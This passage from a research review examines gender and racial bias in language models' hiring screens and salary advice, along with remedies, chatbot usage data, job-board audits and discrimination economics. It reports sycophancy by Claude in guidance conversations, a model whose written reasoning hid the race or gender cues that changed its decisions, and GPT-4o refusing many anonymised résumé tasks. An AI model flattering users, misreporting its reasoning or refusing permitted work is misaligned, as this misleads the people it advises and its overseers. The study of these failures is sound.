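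### Why the screening audits conflict

It would be easy to attribute the Indian results to small, older models, but Llama 3.1 8B was also in the American audit by Gao and colleagues. There it favoured women by 0.84 points, whereas in India it chose men 59% of the time. Something other than the model must explain at least that reversal, and the designs differ in several ways that could:

- **The applicant.** The American prompts included a full profile with education and work history. In the Indian prompts, the title "Mr." or "Ms." was the only difference between two people about whom the model knew nothing else, which left more room for stereotypes about the job.
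- **The job.** Gao and colleagues supplied only the company, job title, location and date. The Indian prompts contained the job description, with all its language about skills, travel and working hours.
- **The range of occupations.** The American jobs were entry-level positions with titles such as analyst, coordinator and assistant. The Indian advertisements also covered male-dominated work such as construction and repair.
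- **The decision.** The American models could accept or reject both applicants, while the Indian prompts asked for one of two.

The wording of a job advertisement can by itself affect how a model screens applicants. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that words associated with assertiveness or cooperation triggered gender bias in recruitment. Inclusive language led models to favour non-White candidates, while coded language about cultural fit led models to penalise them. Two audits of the same model could therefore get opposite results because they took their job advertisements from different sources.

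*Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised résumés that still contained subtle social and cultural clues. It measured more bias when models scored and shortlisted candidates than when they compared candidates directly, the reverse of what Rozado found. The study used a different standard of fairness for each format, which may partly explain this result.

Part of the conflict also disappears because a model can prefer women on average and still follow stereotypes about which jobs suit them. The 22 models in Rozado's study favoured women overall, but favoured them more in occupations where more women already work (correlation 0.48). The Indian audit found the same kind of sorting by occupation.

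### Preferring women but paying them less

*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* tested both hiring and pay with 120 real résumés, five from each of 24 fields, and varied the candidate's name or pronouns. Seven models, acting as hiring managers, answered separate questions about how qualified each candidate was on a scale from 1 to 10, whether to hire them, and what total annual pay to offer.

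Across the models, women were 14.46% more likely to be hired than otherwise identical men, and they generally received higher ratings for their qualifications. Yet most of the models offered women lower pay. The models answered each question independently, so the lower offers could not have been meant to offset a greater chance of being hired. Nghiem and colleagues had found the same pattern in GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.

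Among hundreds of combinations of model, field and prompt, the largest pay gap was 11 cents on the dollar, in Mistral 7B's offers to consultants. With so many combinations and only five résumés per field, some large gaps would occur by chance. When the researchers pooled all the fields, the gap fell below 3 cents. With the basic prompt and stated pronouns, hiring decisions differed significantly by gender in only three of the seven models.

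The models, which include Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0, are also old, and the research began as a 2024 master's thesis. The study shows that a model can favour women in hiring and men in pay, but its figures probably don't apply to the models people use in late 2026.

### What a fair hiring audit leaves unknown

More recent evidence of the same split comes from comparing separate audits of the same models. All four models in the negotiation study by Born and colleagues have also appeared in at least one screening audit:

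| Model | Salary advice to workers (Born and colleagues) | Yes-or-no screening (Gao and colleagues) | Scores for Japanese résumés (Hoffstedde and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Men, by $15,915 | Not tested | Women |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Men | No significant gap | Women |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Men | No significant gap | Not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Men, by $1,594 | Women, by 0.53 points | No significant gap |

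Claude Sonnet 4.6 shows the clearest contrast between advising and screening. When giving salary advice, it had the largest gap in favour of men, but it had the second-strongest preference for women among the Japanese study's five evaluators. The audits also differed in language, occupation and how much they told the model about the person, so the contrast may not be due entirely to the model's role. Post-training that targets hiring decisions more than pay advice is one possible cause.

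Passing a hiring audit doesn't show that a model gives the same salary advice to every demographic group. To find out, a developer has to test the salary advice itself.

A preference for women in screening also wouldn't necessarily make up for lower pay advice. Suppose an employer screens applicants with Llama 3.3 70B, and a woman and an otherwise identical man each need ten callbacks to get one job offer. At the rates Gao and colleagues measured, she would need about 19.5 applications and he would need about 19.7. If both also asked Llama what salary to request and got exactly what it advised, she could earn $1,594 a year less than he would.

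## What causes the gaps, and what reduces them

The audits show that a demographic cue changes a model's advice, but not why. The model may have learned from its training text to associate women with lower pay or certain jobs. Post-training may have weakened that association in some tasks and reversed it in others. The model may also infer a user's group from style or interests, and rely on the group more when it knows little else about the user. These causes could act together, so the most useful evidence comes from experiments that change one and hold the others fixed. Born and colleagues acknowledge that their audit can't do this, so the gap they found could come from the training text, post-training, system prompts or the way the software picks words.

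### Associations in the training text

Researchers can look for learned associations by having a model finish a sentence. In *Exposing the Unsaid*, Pelossi, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026) had a small version of the Apertus model complete "After receiving their degree, [name] wants to become a". They used 15 women's names and 15 men's names, and sampled 15 continuations for each. The model often chose caring, assisting or teaching jobs after women's names, and more often chose sport, executive work and other professions after men's names.

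A sample of continuations misses likely words that the model didn't happen to generate. Pelossi and colleagues therefore also looked up each word's average probability after each set of names, and divided each average by the sum of the two. A result of 0.5 for both sets means the names made no difference to the word's average probability.

| Next word | Women's names | Men's names |
|---|---|---|
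| Teacher | 60.2% | 39.8% |
| Lawyer | 48.7% | 51.3% |
| Doctor | 40.7% | 59.3% |
| Professional | 31.4% | 68.6% |

"Teacher" was about 1.5 times as likely after a woman's name, and "doctor" about 1.5 times as likely after a man's. The large gap for "professional" is partly about sport, because the word often led to phrases like "professional soccer player". The samples are small, and the result for "nurse" is based on only eight continuations. The study also describes the model both as a base model and as one trained to follow instructions, so it's unclear how much post-training these associations had survived. In GPT-2 XL, an older model with no such training, the same method found "religious" about four times as likely in descriptions of people from Arab countries as in those of people from Western countries. That association almost certainly came from its training text.

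If the gaps in models' advice simply came from labour-market patterns in their training text, they should resemble real gaps, and for job suggestions they partly do. Salinas and colleagues compared their results with 2021 US labour statistics and found that when men held most of the jobs in an occupation, ChatGPT often suggested it more to men. LLaMA followed a similar pattern, though it slightly favoured women for police officer and engineer. The resemblance was much weaker for pay. ChatGPT's pay estimates were almost equal for men and women, and LLaMA's differed by less than real earnings do.

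Nghiem and colleagues found the same for recommended salaries, with gender gaps of about 1% or less where the official gap averaged 13%. The models they tested had clearly learned what jobs pay, since the recommended and official medians correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 across occupations. But the models' gender gaps differed from the official ones by an average of 12 to 13 percentage points, compared with 13 points for a model that recommended identical pay to everyone.

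The training text may still be a cause of the gaps in advice. The official figures compare men and women who may differ in experience, hours and employer, while the audit compared candidates with the same biography. So someone who knew the labour market perfectly would recommend a gap smaller than 13% for a man and a woman who were otherwise identical.

The models' ranking of the groups is harder to explain as a copy of official statistics. Asian men had the highest median earnings in the official data, but neither model ever recommended the highest salary to them. White men always came first or second. This comparison is rough because the official medians also reflect which occupations each group works in. Hiring choices departed from the statistics even more. Of 30 occupations, 15 were male-dominated and 15 were female-dominated. The models mostly picked women's names in 14 of the female-dominated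 occupations, but also in eight or nine of the male-dominated ones, which copying the labour market wouldn't produce.

### Post-training

Researchers can isolate the effect of post-training by comparing a model before and after it. Forcada Rodríguez and colleagues did this for job suggestions and found that the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B was far more even across demographic groups than the base version. The change that Gao and colleagues found across generations of screening models is weaker evidence of post-training's effect, because newer models also differ in size and training text.

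Post-training may also overcorrect. Hoffstedde and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason that models favored women when scoring Japanese résumés in their study. They note that the preference tended to be stronger in Western commercial models with extensive post-training, but their study design can't establish the cause.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found a similar preference when they had models screen real résumés. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men. They suspected that diversity language in a description of Meta's company culture had triggered the preference, but the gaps stayed about the same size when they deleted that language. The preference doesn't seem to depend on such language in the prompt, so training is a more likely source.

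But training can't have overcorrected everywhere, since Born and colleagues found lower salary advice for women. Perhaps developers trained their models against bias in hiring decisions but not in dollar figures, because hiring bias attracts tests and regulation. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* notes that New York City, for example, requires bias audits of automated hiring tools.

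Nobody seems to have tested this idea. A developer could test it by saving a copy of one model at each stage of post-training and asking every copy whom to interview and what salary to request. If the idea is right, the hiring gap should change a lot from copy to copy, and the salary gap should change much less.

Born and colleagues suggest a different mechanism, in which models give the answer that someone of the user's gender would be expected to like. Post-training often rewards answers that people like, so if they are right, it could help cause the salary gap as well as fail to remove it fully. Their data fit this explanation but, as they say, can't establish it.

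### What the model infers about the user

A user who never mentions their gender can still get gendered advice if the model infers it. *Reading Between the Prompts* looked for such inferences inside three small open models. Before predicting a word, a model converts the text so far into long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the user's apparent group from these activations.

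The conversations were simulated requests for advice about food, drinks, hobbies and personality. When the topics were stereotypically Asian, the probe classified Gemma 2 9B's user as Asian 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% for conversations without stereotypes. When users stated their gender and then discussed interests associated with another gender, the probe still found the wrong gender in Llama 3.1 8B up to 38.6% of the time. When the simulated user asked "What is my race?" or "What is my gender?", the models almost never named the stereotyped group, so a user can't find out what a model has inferred just by asking it.

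A probe shows that the information is present, but not that it affects the answer. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested whether it does, using film recommendations. They wrote matched conversations with and without subtle cues to race, gender or age, and measured how much each cue changed the activations. In the clearest cases, a larger change in the activations went with a larger change in the recommended films (correlations reached 0.87). Removing the part of the activations associated with a cue often reduced the cue's effect on the recommendations, so that part probably helped cause the effect.

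Cues to Black identity changed the recommendations in all five models, while cues to White identity changed them in none. When two cues appeared together, their combined effect was 28% to 38% smaller than the sum of their separate effects. If salary advice behaves similarly, adding a race gap to a gender gap would not accurately predict what a model would recommend to a Black woman.

These results don't show that the model first infers the user's identity. When a user mentions Kwanzaa, a model may recommend related films because of the topic. A person's interests should also matter much more for film recommendations than for salary figures. The closest evidence on pay comes from Tonneau and colleagues, who found that the race GPT-5.2 inferred for a user predicted its salary advice better than the actual cue did.

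Even less is known about stored memory. There seems to be no published test of whether a chatbot's memory of a user changes its pay advice. *Tailored to you* instructed the models not to speculate about users beyond the information provided, so it couldn't measure the effect of inferred traits, which it calls an important gap.

### When the prompt leaves things out

When a prompt gives little detail about the user, a model may also guess the rest from the user's demographic group. Adding detail shrank the differences in the school counselling audit by Adamczyk and colleagues, but adding biographies didn't reliably shrink them in the salary audit by Nghiem and colleagues.

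Missing information about the applicant can't explain the results of Karvonen and Marks either. The models they tested had full résumés, and the gaps grew when the prompt also described the employer. Extra text probably reduces a gap only if it supplies what the model would otherwise infer from a stereotype. For example, a counsellor can use grades to judge whether a student is ready for university, but a negotiator can't work out from a biography how much salary to ask for first.

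### The case for different advice

The models may have learned something true about women's average preferences, or about how employers react when women negotiate hard for higher pay. If so, that could be a reason to give men and women different advice.

In the audit by Born and colleagues, the models' priorities followed a stereotype, but the audit can't show whether that stereotype matches what job candidates want. Finding out would take a survey of candidates.

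Born and colleagues consider it statistical discrimination to apply a group's average preference to someone who has stated none, even if the average is accurate. They also argue that preferences depend on workplace norms, expected childcare and how much flexible work harms a career, so a model that learns from past choices may help preserve the conditions that shaped them.

Guessing a user's priorities from their gender is also less accurate than asking, which a chatbot can easily do. Suppose 60% of women and 40% of men would choose flexible hours over company shares. An adviser who went by gender would get the priority right for 60% of clients, while one who asked would get it right for nearly all of them.

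The argument about penalties applies better to the salary gap. If employers punish women for asking for a lot, a woman could be better off asking for less. Amanatullah and Morris (2010), cited in *ACE* (2024), a paper on an AI negotiation coach, found that women negotiate less assertively than men partly because they fear backlash. The difference shrinks when people negotiate on someone else's behalf. This is evidence that women expect a penalty, but it doesn't measure the penalty, so an adviser can't use it to decide whether to lower a woman's target by $1,594 or $15,915.

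One audit result fits this defence. Geiger and colleagues found a gender gap when the graduate asked for advice but not when the hiring manager did, and only the person asking for money risks backlash. But the models that Nghiem and colleagues tested recommended lower pay for women even when acting as the employer, a role with no backlash to avoid.

An adviser who lowers a woman's salary figure for her own protection should tell her so, but some evidence suggests a model might not. Karvonen and Marks had Claude 4 Sonnet reason step by step about job applicants. They examined 63 résumés for which its decision changed with the applicant's race or gender, and the written reasoning never mentioned either.

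### Tests of remedies

Researchers have tested several ways to reduce the gaps, though mostly in hiring.

| Remedy | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to ignore name and gender (Hoffstedde and colleagues) | Scoring Japanese résumés | Gap went from 0.162 to 0.137 points; change not significant |
| Fairness statement or request for reasons (*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*) | Employer's hiring and pay decisions | No consistent improvement |
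| Anti-bias instructions (Karvonen and Marks) | Screening real résumés | Gaps near zero in simple prompts, but up to 12 percentage points with realistic details |
| Removing the name (Hoffstedde and colleagues) | Scoring Japanese résumés | Gap of 0.139 points fell by 0.135 |
| Adding a relevant number (*What's in a Name?*) | Employer's salary offers, purchases and other decisions | Most differences disappeared |
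| Editing activations (Karvonen and Marks) | Screening real résumés | Gaps always below 2.5 percentage points |
| Editing activations (Yan and colleagues) | Film recommendations | Up to 9.2 times the effect of an instruction in one model; mixed in others |

(The two starting gaps for the Japanese résumés come from separate statistical models.)

**Instructions.** Karvonen and Marks tested four anti-bias instructions, from a short reminder about discrimination law to a detailed statement of fairness principles. With simple prompts, the gaps were close to zero. They then added details a real hiring system might include, such as the company's name, location and culture. With the same anti-bias instructions, Mistral Small 24B's racial gap rose from 2 to 11 percentage points, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Step-by-step reasoning removed these gaps,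 but gaps returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

Instructions can also have side effects. In the Japanese study, Llama 3.3 70B's slight preference for women became statistically significant only after the model was told to ignore gender. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, the largest pay gap occurred when the prompt included a statement about diversity, equity and inclusion, though chance may explain much of that gap. Asking the models to give reasons made them 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone.

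**Removing the name** takes the cue away instead of asking the model to ignore it. Even in the Japanese study, where the name was the only cue, this caused a practical problem, because GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests in which a placeholder replaced the name.

Real résumés contain cues to an applicant's demographic group other than a name. Karvonen and Marks added alumni network membership to anonymised résumés, either from a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or from Georgetown or Emory. The models favoured the applicants from the historically Black colleges. Someone asking a chatbot about pay can easily leave out her name, but her writing style and earlier conversations may still reveal her group.

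**A market benchmark.** The encouraging results from *What's in a Name?* come from questions about what to offer someone else. They may not apply to workers asking about their own pay, because DeepSeek V3.2's answers in the Indian audit still varied widely when the prompt stated the salary on offer.

**Editing activations.** Karvonen and Marks got their best results by changing the model's internal numbers. They ran each model on texts that differed in race or gender and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between two groups' averages, after some rescaling, defines a direction, **u**, which works like a scale with one group toward each end. As the model reads a résumé, the software finds where the activations, **v**, fall on that scale and moves them to *b*, the midpoint between the groups:

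**v**′ = **v** − (**v**·**u** − *b*)**u**

Here **v**·**u** is the original position on the scale, the only part of **v** that the edit changes. The researchers made this edit for race and gender throughout the model.

The directions came from artificial scenarios, but the edit also worked on real résumés and greatly reduced the gap in the college test. The edit also lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points. The method requires access to the model's internals, so a developer could build it into a product, but a user or a company that rents a closed model could not.

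This method may also be harder to apply to advice than to hiring. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, a related method worked well when it pushed the models' activations toward an identity the user had stated. When users had not stated an identity, the researchers pushed the activations toward "no information" instead, and the models' answers then mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. Most people who ask about pay do not state their identity.

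Yan and colleagues found that removing one of a user's traits could also change recommendations linked to another. The edit significantly reduced the stereotyped film recommendations it targeted in only 7 of 18 tests, and it left recommendations linked to the other trait unchanged in only 3 of those 7. They regard the method as a way to study causes, not as a finished remedy.

None of these remedies has been tested on the salary advice that models give workers. Born and colleagues argue that such a test should cover the whole negotiation, not just the salary. Otherwise a developer could equalise the dollar figures while parental leave stayed near the top of women's lists and company shares near the bottom. They also suggest that a system could use personalisation to counteract stereotypes, for instance by giving shares more prominence in advice to women. That might narrow the gap, but the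 model would still vary its advice by the user's gender.

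## What is known about systems in use

Almost all audits so far have tested models outside the chat products that people use, so those products' answers could be more or less biased than the answers audited. OpenAI and Anthropic have published a lot about how people use their chatbots, but neither company's studies compare the salary figures that the chatbots give men and women.

### What people ask

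The main source on pay questions is OpenAI's *ChatGPT and the price of work* (2026). In January and February 2026, Americans sent the consumer version of ChatGPT nearly 3 million messages a day about wages, compensation or earnings. That figure counts messages, and one person considering a job offer could easily send ten. Automated classifiers sorted a sample of conversations, and no researcher read them.

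Many of these messages leave little room for bias. The largest category, at 26.3%, is arithmetic such as converting an hourly wage to a yearly salary. Questions about a specific role (18.5%), a role at a particular company (11.0%) and an occupation or career in general (10.5%) are closer to the audit prompts. These three categories make up 40% of the messages, or about 1.2 million a day if the shares hold for all 3 million. Another 18.4% are about what a business might earn.

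People ask models about pay most often for fields where it varies widely, such as creative work and management. Across broad occupation groups, a group's share of pay questions correlated at 0.69 with the spread of pay within the group and at 0.44 with its median pay. Published averages are least useful to workers in these fields, and a model can give a wider range of plausible figures.

OpenAI also inferred users' gender from their first names and compared what they asked. For most types of pay question, the differences were small. The share of pay questions that involved calculations was 3.2 percentage points higher among users with feminine names, who asked slightly less often about pay at particular companies. The differences were larger for questions about starting a business, where the share about personal services was 9.2 points higher among users with feminine names and the share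 about skilled trades and construction was 6.8 points higher among those with masculine names. Men and women could therefore receive different earnings figures even if the model gave everyone the same answer to the same question. OpenAI did not publish a comparison of the answers, although it had inferred users' gender and could presumably have classified the replies too.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examines conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. From a random sample of a million conversations in March and April 2026, Anthropic kept about 639,000 from unique users. Roughly 6% of these asked for such guidance, and 26% of those, or nearly 10,000 conversations, were about work and careers. The study excluded requests for information, so "Should I take this job?" would count but "What does a nurse earn?" would not. Its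 numbers therefore aren't comparable with OpenAI's.

Anthropic found that Claude was sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with or praised the user too readily, in 9% of the guidance conversations overall and in 18% of those where the user pushed back. A user who objects that a suggested salary sounds greedy might therefore get the model to suggest a lower one. Anthropic didn't test this or compare demographic groups. It also notes that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind.

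### What WorkerBench measures

OpenAI's report also introduced WorkerBench, a project to test how well its models serve workers. In the first test, OpenAI asked GPT-5.4 "What was the mean wage in the US for [Occupation] in 2024?" for hundreds of occupations and told it to use an official source. OpenAI compared the answers with the government's occupational wage statistics. The average error was $101, or 0.1%, and 99.8% of the numerical answers were within 10% of the official figure.

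This is close to a look-up test, because the official figure exists and the prompt tells the model where to find it. An opening salary request has no such correct answer. OpenAI acknowledges that the test leaves out local labour markets, pay at individual firms, bonuses, company shares and experience, and that these are often what workers care about most.

WorkerBench's prompt contains no demographic cue, so it can't detect differences in recommended pay between demographic groups. A model could score almost perfectly and still advise women to ask for less than men. GPT-5.4 was also in the Indian audit by Nair and colleagues, where its advice to otherwise identical users was far less consistent.

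Adding "I am a woman" to the WorkerBench prompt probably wouldn't reveal much, because the official average is the same whoever asks. A useful extension would ask the model what salary to request when opening a negotiation, with and without that sentence, and compare the answers.

OpenAI has an obvious interest in the result. It built the test, ran it on its own model, and published it alongside an argument that chatbots help workers by making pay information easy to get. It filed the announcement, *Equipping workers with insights about compensation* (2026), under "Global Affairs". The announcement refers to median wages, while the report and its prompt use means. The report mentions a comparison by metropolitan area but gives error figures only for national wages. The national result is still credible because anyone can repeat the prompt and check the answers against public tables, but it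 is too narrow to show that ChatGPT gives good pay advice.

### Does ChatGPT answer differently when it has the user's name?

The same OpenAI report describes ChatGPT as an anonymous way to ask about pay. Other users can't see the question, but the model may well have the user's name. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study by a team at OpenAI, reports that ChatGPT had access to a name in about 15% of chats. It is the largest test of whether having the name changes the replies.

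The researchers started with 1.1 million English prompts that ChatGPT's paying subscribers had sent up to January 2024. They took the first message of a conversation and generated new replies as if the user had a different name, such as Ashley or Anthony. The model received the name through either ChatGPT's memory or a profile that users can write about themselves. The researchers tested six models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview, and sorted common requests into 66 tasks.

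GPT-4o then compared the replies two at a time. The researchers hid which reply belonged to which name, and asked whether giving one reply to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype. Advising Mary to become a nurse and John to become a doctor would count. But this could also happen by chance, so they subtracted the cases that went the other way:

net rate = share of pairs that fit a harmful stereotype − share that fit it in reverse

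Like the signed pay gap, the net rate averages zero for a model that ignores the name.

The net rate for gender was below 0.1% for every model in a random sample of chats, but it was higher in some tasks, especially open-ended ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2% when writing stories, while the other models stayed below 1% on all 66 tasks. Eloundou and colleagues found no significant difference in the quality of replies by gender or race. GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with human ratings for gender (correlation 0.86). The agreement was weaker for race, and only 0.34 for comparisons between Hispanic and White names, so the racial results are less reliable.

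Across tasks, stereotype rates were about twice as high when the model got the user's name from ChatGPT's memory as when it got the name from the user's profile. Profile information comes with an instruction that it is irrelevant to 99% of requests, which may explain part of the difference. An audit that puts a name in the prompt may therefore give a different result from one that uses the product's memory.

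Eloundou and colleagues also compared four models before and after reinforcement learning, the stage of post-training that rewards preferred answers. On a selection of tasks that included career advice, cover letters and performance reviews, stereotype rates were roughly 3 to 12 times lower after this stage.

### What a stereotype score can miss

Eight of the 66 tasks concern employment: career advice, explaining a job, preparing for an interview, providing interview questions, and writing a résumé, cover letter, performance review or job description. None is about salary, but salary questions could fall under career advice or outside the 66 tasks, which cover only about 30% of prompts.

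GPT-4o mini's career advice differed very slightly by name. Replies to men's names were more detailed and had clearer headings, while replies to women's names were more personable and concise. GPT-4o judged the reply to the man's name to be more detailed in 51.7% of pairs, where 50% would mean no difference, and its judgements about style matched people's only loosely. In a smaller test with written profiles, users who mentioned a hearing or visual impairment got replies with little stereotyping in most tasks, but career advice was an exception.

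This method could easily miss a salary gap. GPT-4o is instructed to ignore minor differences between replies, so if one long reply suggested $95,000 and the other $96,000, with otherwise the same advice, it would probably find no stereotype. Yet if women usually got the lower figure, the gap in recommended pay would be about 1%, similar to the gaps in several of the audits. To find it, OpenAI would need to extract the dollar figures and compare the averages for men and women.

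The average over all chats can also hide a problem in a rare kind of request. If users asked for pay advice in 1% of chats, and the net stereotype rate in those chats were 5%, they would add only 0.05 percentage points to the overall rate. A low overall rate is therefore good evidence that ChatGPT seldom gives blatantly stereotyped replies because of a name, but weak evidence about its pay advice.

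OpenAI still uses a version of the test. The system card for GPT-5.6, a document on the model's safety testing, describes over 600 prompts that follow a greeting in which the user gives a typically male or female name. OpenAI chose prompts that had produced high rates of bias in GPT-4o mini, and it divides the result by ten to estimate the rate in ordinary use. GPT-4o still does the rating, and the score still measures harmful stereotypes, not differences in recommended pay.

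Like other audits that change only a name, both versions of the test miss bias that depends on how people write or what they ask about.

### Job boards

Job boards that recommend vacancies to people who have filled in a profile are a better-studied example of automated advice to workers. Their recommenders rank existing job advertisements, whereas chatbots compose answers and can suggest what salary to request. But job seekers, like chatbot users, see only their own results.

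In *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems*, Zhang and Kuhn (2025) audited the four largest job boards in China. They created 2,240 profiles, in pairs that were identical except for gender and a name to match it. Each profile described a worker looking for a new job in their current occupation, industry and city. Zhang and Kuhn recorded the recommendations as soon as they published each pair, then used every profile to apply to its top ten recommendations on three occasions, two weeks apart. By April 2021 they had collected 177,320 recommendations.

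Of the jobs recommended to each person, 87.6% also went to the other member of the pair. The gaps come entirely from the remaining 12.4%, and they shrink when averaged over all the recommendations:

| Feature of the jobs | Jobs shown to only one of the pair | All recommended jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised pay | 1.54% higher for men | 0.2% higher for men |
| Experience requested | 7.2% more for men | 0.9% more for men |
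| Stereotypically female wording | 0.58 standard deviations more for women | 0.07 more for women |
| Stereotypically male wording | 0.13 standard deviations more for men | 0.02 more for men |

The overall pay gap is about 390 yuan a year, or roughly $60, on an average advertised salary of 206,000 yuan. That is much smaller than the gaps Born and colleagues found in salary advice. One likely reason is that a recommender can only choose among real vacancies in the requested field, most of which suit both people equally well, whereas a language model can produce any figure.

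The job advertisements differed more in wording than in pay. Women saw more advertisements that mentioned patience, carefulness, physical appearance, parental leave and regular hours. Men saw more that mentioned leadership, working under pressure, night work, travel and company shares. Part of this list closely resembles the priorities that language models gave men and women in the negotiation audit, although the technology is different.

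Zhang and Kuhn collected the first recommendations before the applicants had clicked on anything and before recruiters could react. The boards could use only what was in the profiles, which differed only in gender and name. The recommendations already showed systematic gaps, so the matching software must have used gender. (The software could have inferred gender from the name, but this is unlikely because every profile had to state gender.) These initial gaps were large enough to account for nearly all of those in the full experiment.

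The difference in stereotypically female wording grew from just over 0.04 standard deviations to more than 0.10 over the experiment. When recruiters viewed a pair's profiles more often, the pair's later recommendations differed more, which suggests that the boards were adjusting recommendations in response to recruiters' interest. The profiles' applications may also have contributed, since applying to a recommended job can lead to recommendations for similar jobs. The gaps in pay and experience did not clearly grow.

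Real applicants might ignore recommendations they don't like, so the experiment can't show how much the boards change which jobs men and women apply for. But following a recommendation can take little effort. On three of the four boards, applicants could apply to a list of similar jobs with one button. Zhang and Kuhn point out that men and women may then appear to prefer different jobs partly because they were shown different ones.

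The results may not apply to other countries or to newer recommenders. Chinese law allows a job board to use gender in its recommendations, and the data are more than five years old. The experiment also couldn't detect whether a board steered women out of well-paid occupations, because both people in a pair asked for the same narrow type of job.

### Job advertisements on social networks

Platforms also decide who sees a paid job advertisement. Even when an employer asks for a mixed audience, the delivery software may show the advertisement mainly to one gender because it predicts who will respond. Ali and colleagues demonstrated this on Facebook in 2019. In 2021, Imana and colleagues compared advertisements for jobs with similar requirements and again found that Facebook's delivery differed by gender, but found no such difference on LinkedIn.

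Advertisers can see only summary statistics about who received an advertisement. Zhang and Kuhn note that researchers using this method have limited control over the qualifications of the people who see it. The job-board audit is better evidence that gender itself changes what an otherwise identical person sees.

### Which rules apply

The best-known rules on AI in employment concern tools that employers use. The EU AI Act classifies systems for recruiting and selecting workers as high-risk, including those that target job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates. High-risk systems must meet requirements on data quality, documentation and human oversight. These requirements were originally to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in 2023, requires employers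 and employment agencies to obtain an independent bias audit before using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion. Derek Mobley has sued Workday, which sells hiring software, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. In 2024 a federal judge let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as an agent of the employers who used its software. In 2025 the judge allowed the age claims to proceed as a nationwide collective action. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated.

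None of these appears to cover a general chatbot that tells a worker what salary to request. The chatbot isn't selecting anyone for the employer, the New York audit requirement applies to hiring and promotion decisions, and the theory in the Workday case depends on an employer having delegated part of its hiring. Advice to students could be treated differently, because the EU Act also lists systems that assess what level of education a person should receive within a school or college. That provision might cover a school's use of a model for the kind of counselling Adamczyk and colleagues tested, but probably not a student's use of the same model at home. General discrimination or consumer law might still apply to biased advice, but a worker bringing a claim would need evidence of what the chatbot would have told someone else.

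## How biased advice could change investment in skills: the theory

If a chatbot tells a woman that a job pays less than it does, and she believes it, she may decide that training for the job isn't worth the cost. For fifty years, economists have studied the closely related question of how employers' beliefs about a group can change how much its members invest in skills. Replacing the employer's belief with one that the worker gets from an adviser is a small change to their models.

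### When employers judge people by their group

An employer who can't observe an applicant's skill has to estimate it from a noisy signal, such as a test or an interview, and may also use the average for the applicant's group. Phelps formalised this kind of statistical discrimination in 1972. It requires incomplete information but no dislike of the group. In the version that Fang and Moro (2010) set out in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, the employer's best estimate is a weighted average:

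estimated skill = k × signal + (1 − k) × group average

The weight k is the variance of skill within the group divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the signal's error. It is close to 1 when the signal is precise and close to 0 when the signal is poor.

Two applicants with the same test score can then get different pay because their groups, usually called W and B in this literature, have different averages. If k is 0.5 and the averages are 100 for W and 90 for B, an employer who sees a score of 110 values a W applicant at 105 and a B applicant at 100.

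The same thing can happen when the averages are equal but the signal is less precise for B, perhaps because interviewers understand B applicants less well. Suppose both groups average 100, and k is 0.8 for W and 0.5 for B. At a score of 120, the employer values a W applicant at 116 and a B applicant at 110. At a score of 80, the values are 84 and 90. High-scoring B applicants are therefore paid less than W applicants with the same score, and low-scoring ones are paid more, although average pay is the same in both groups.

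People in Phelps's model can't change their own skill. Lundberg and Startz (1983), in *Private Discrimination and Social Intervention in Competitive Labor Markets*, let them train before they look for work. Fang and Moro summarise the result. Each unit of training adds b to a worker's skill, and X units cost cX²/2, so every further unit costs more than the one before. The employer's estimate rises by only k for each unit of skill that the worker adds, so the best choice is:

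X = k × b / c

If b and c are equal, W workers choose 0.8 units of training and B workers choose 0.5. The groups start out equally able, but B workers end up less skilled and earn less on average.

The group average doesn't appear in this formula. An employer's low opinion of group B lowers a B worker's pay by the same amount whether she trains or not, so it gives her no reason to train less. Her decision depends on how much her pay rises when she trains, including when her information comes from a chatbot.

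### Beliefs that confirm themselves

Lundberg and Startz still needed the signals to be less precise for one group. Arrow (1971), in *The Theory of Discrimination*, a working paper that came out in its final form in 1973, needed no difference between the groups at all. In this model, an employer pays for a test that reveals whether an applicant is skilled. If few members of a group are skilled, the employer has to test more people to find one, and competition between employers passes that cost on to the group's skilled workers:

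wage = output − cost of a test / share of the group that is skilled

Suppose a skilled worker produces 100, a test costs 20, and unskilled work pays 30. If employers believe 80% of W workers are skilled, they pay skilled W workers 75, so the skill raises a W worker's pay by 45. If they believe 50% of B workers are skilled, they pay skilled B workers 60, so the skill raises a B worker's pay by only 30. Both beliefs can be correct if, in each group, 80% of people could acquire the skill for 45 or less and 50% could do so for 30 or less. Employers' beliefs then lead two identical groups to make different choices, which confirm those beliefs.

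Fang and Moro point out a flaw in Arrow's version. An unskilled worker who takes the skilled job ends up with no pay, so no unskilled worker should agree to take it, and employers would then have no reason to test workers' skills.

### Coate and Loury's model, step by step

Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, rebuilt the idea so that both groups earn the same in the same job but may have different chances of getting the better job. They reasoned that unequal pay for the same work is fairly easy to detect, while bias in who gets promoted is subtler. Events in the model happen in this order:

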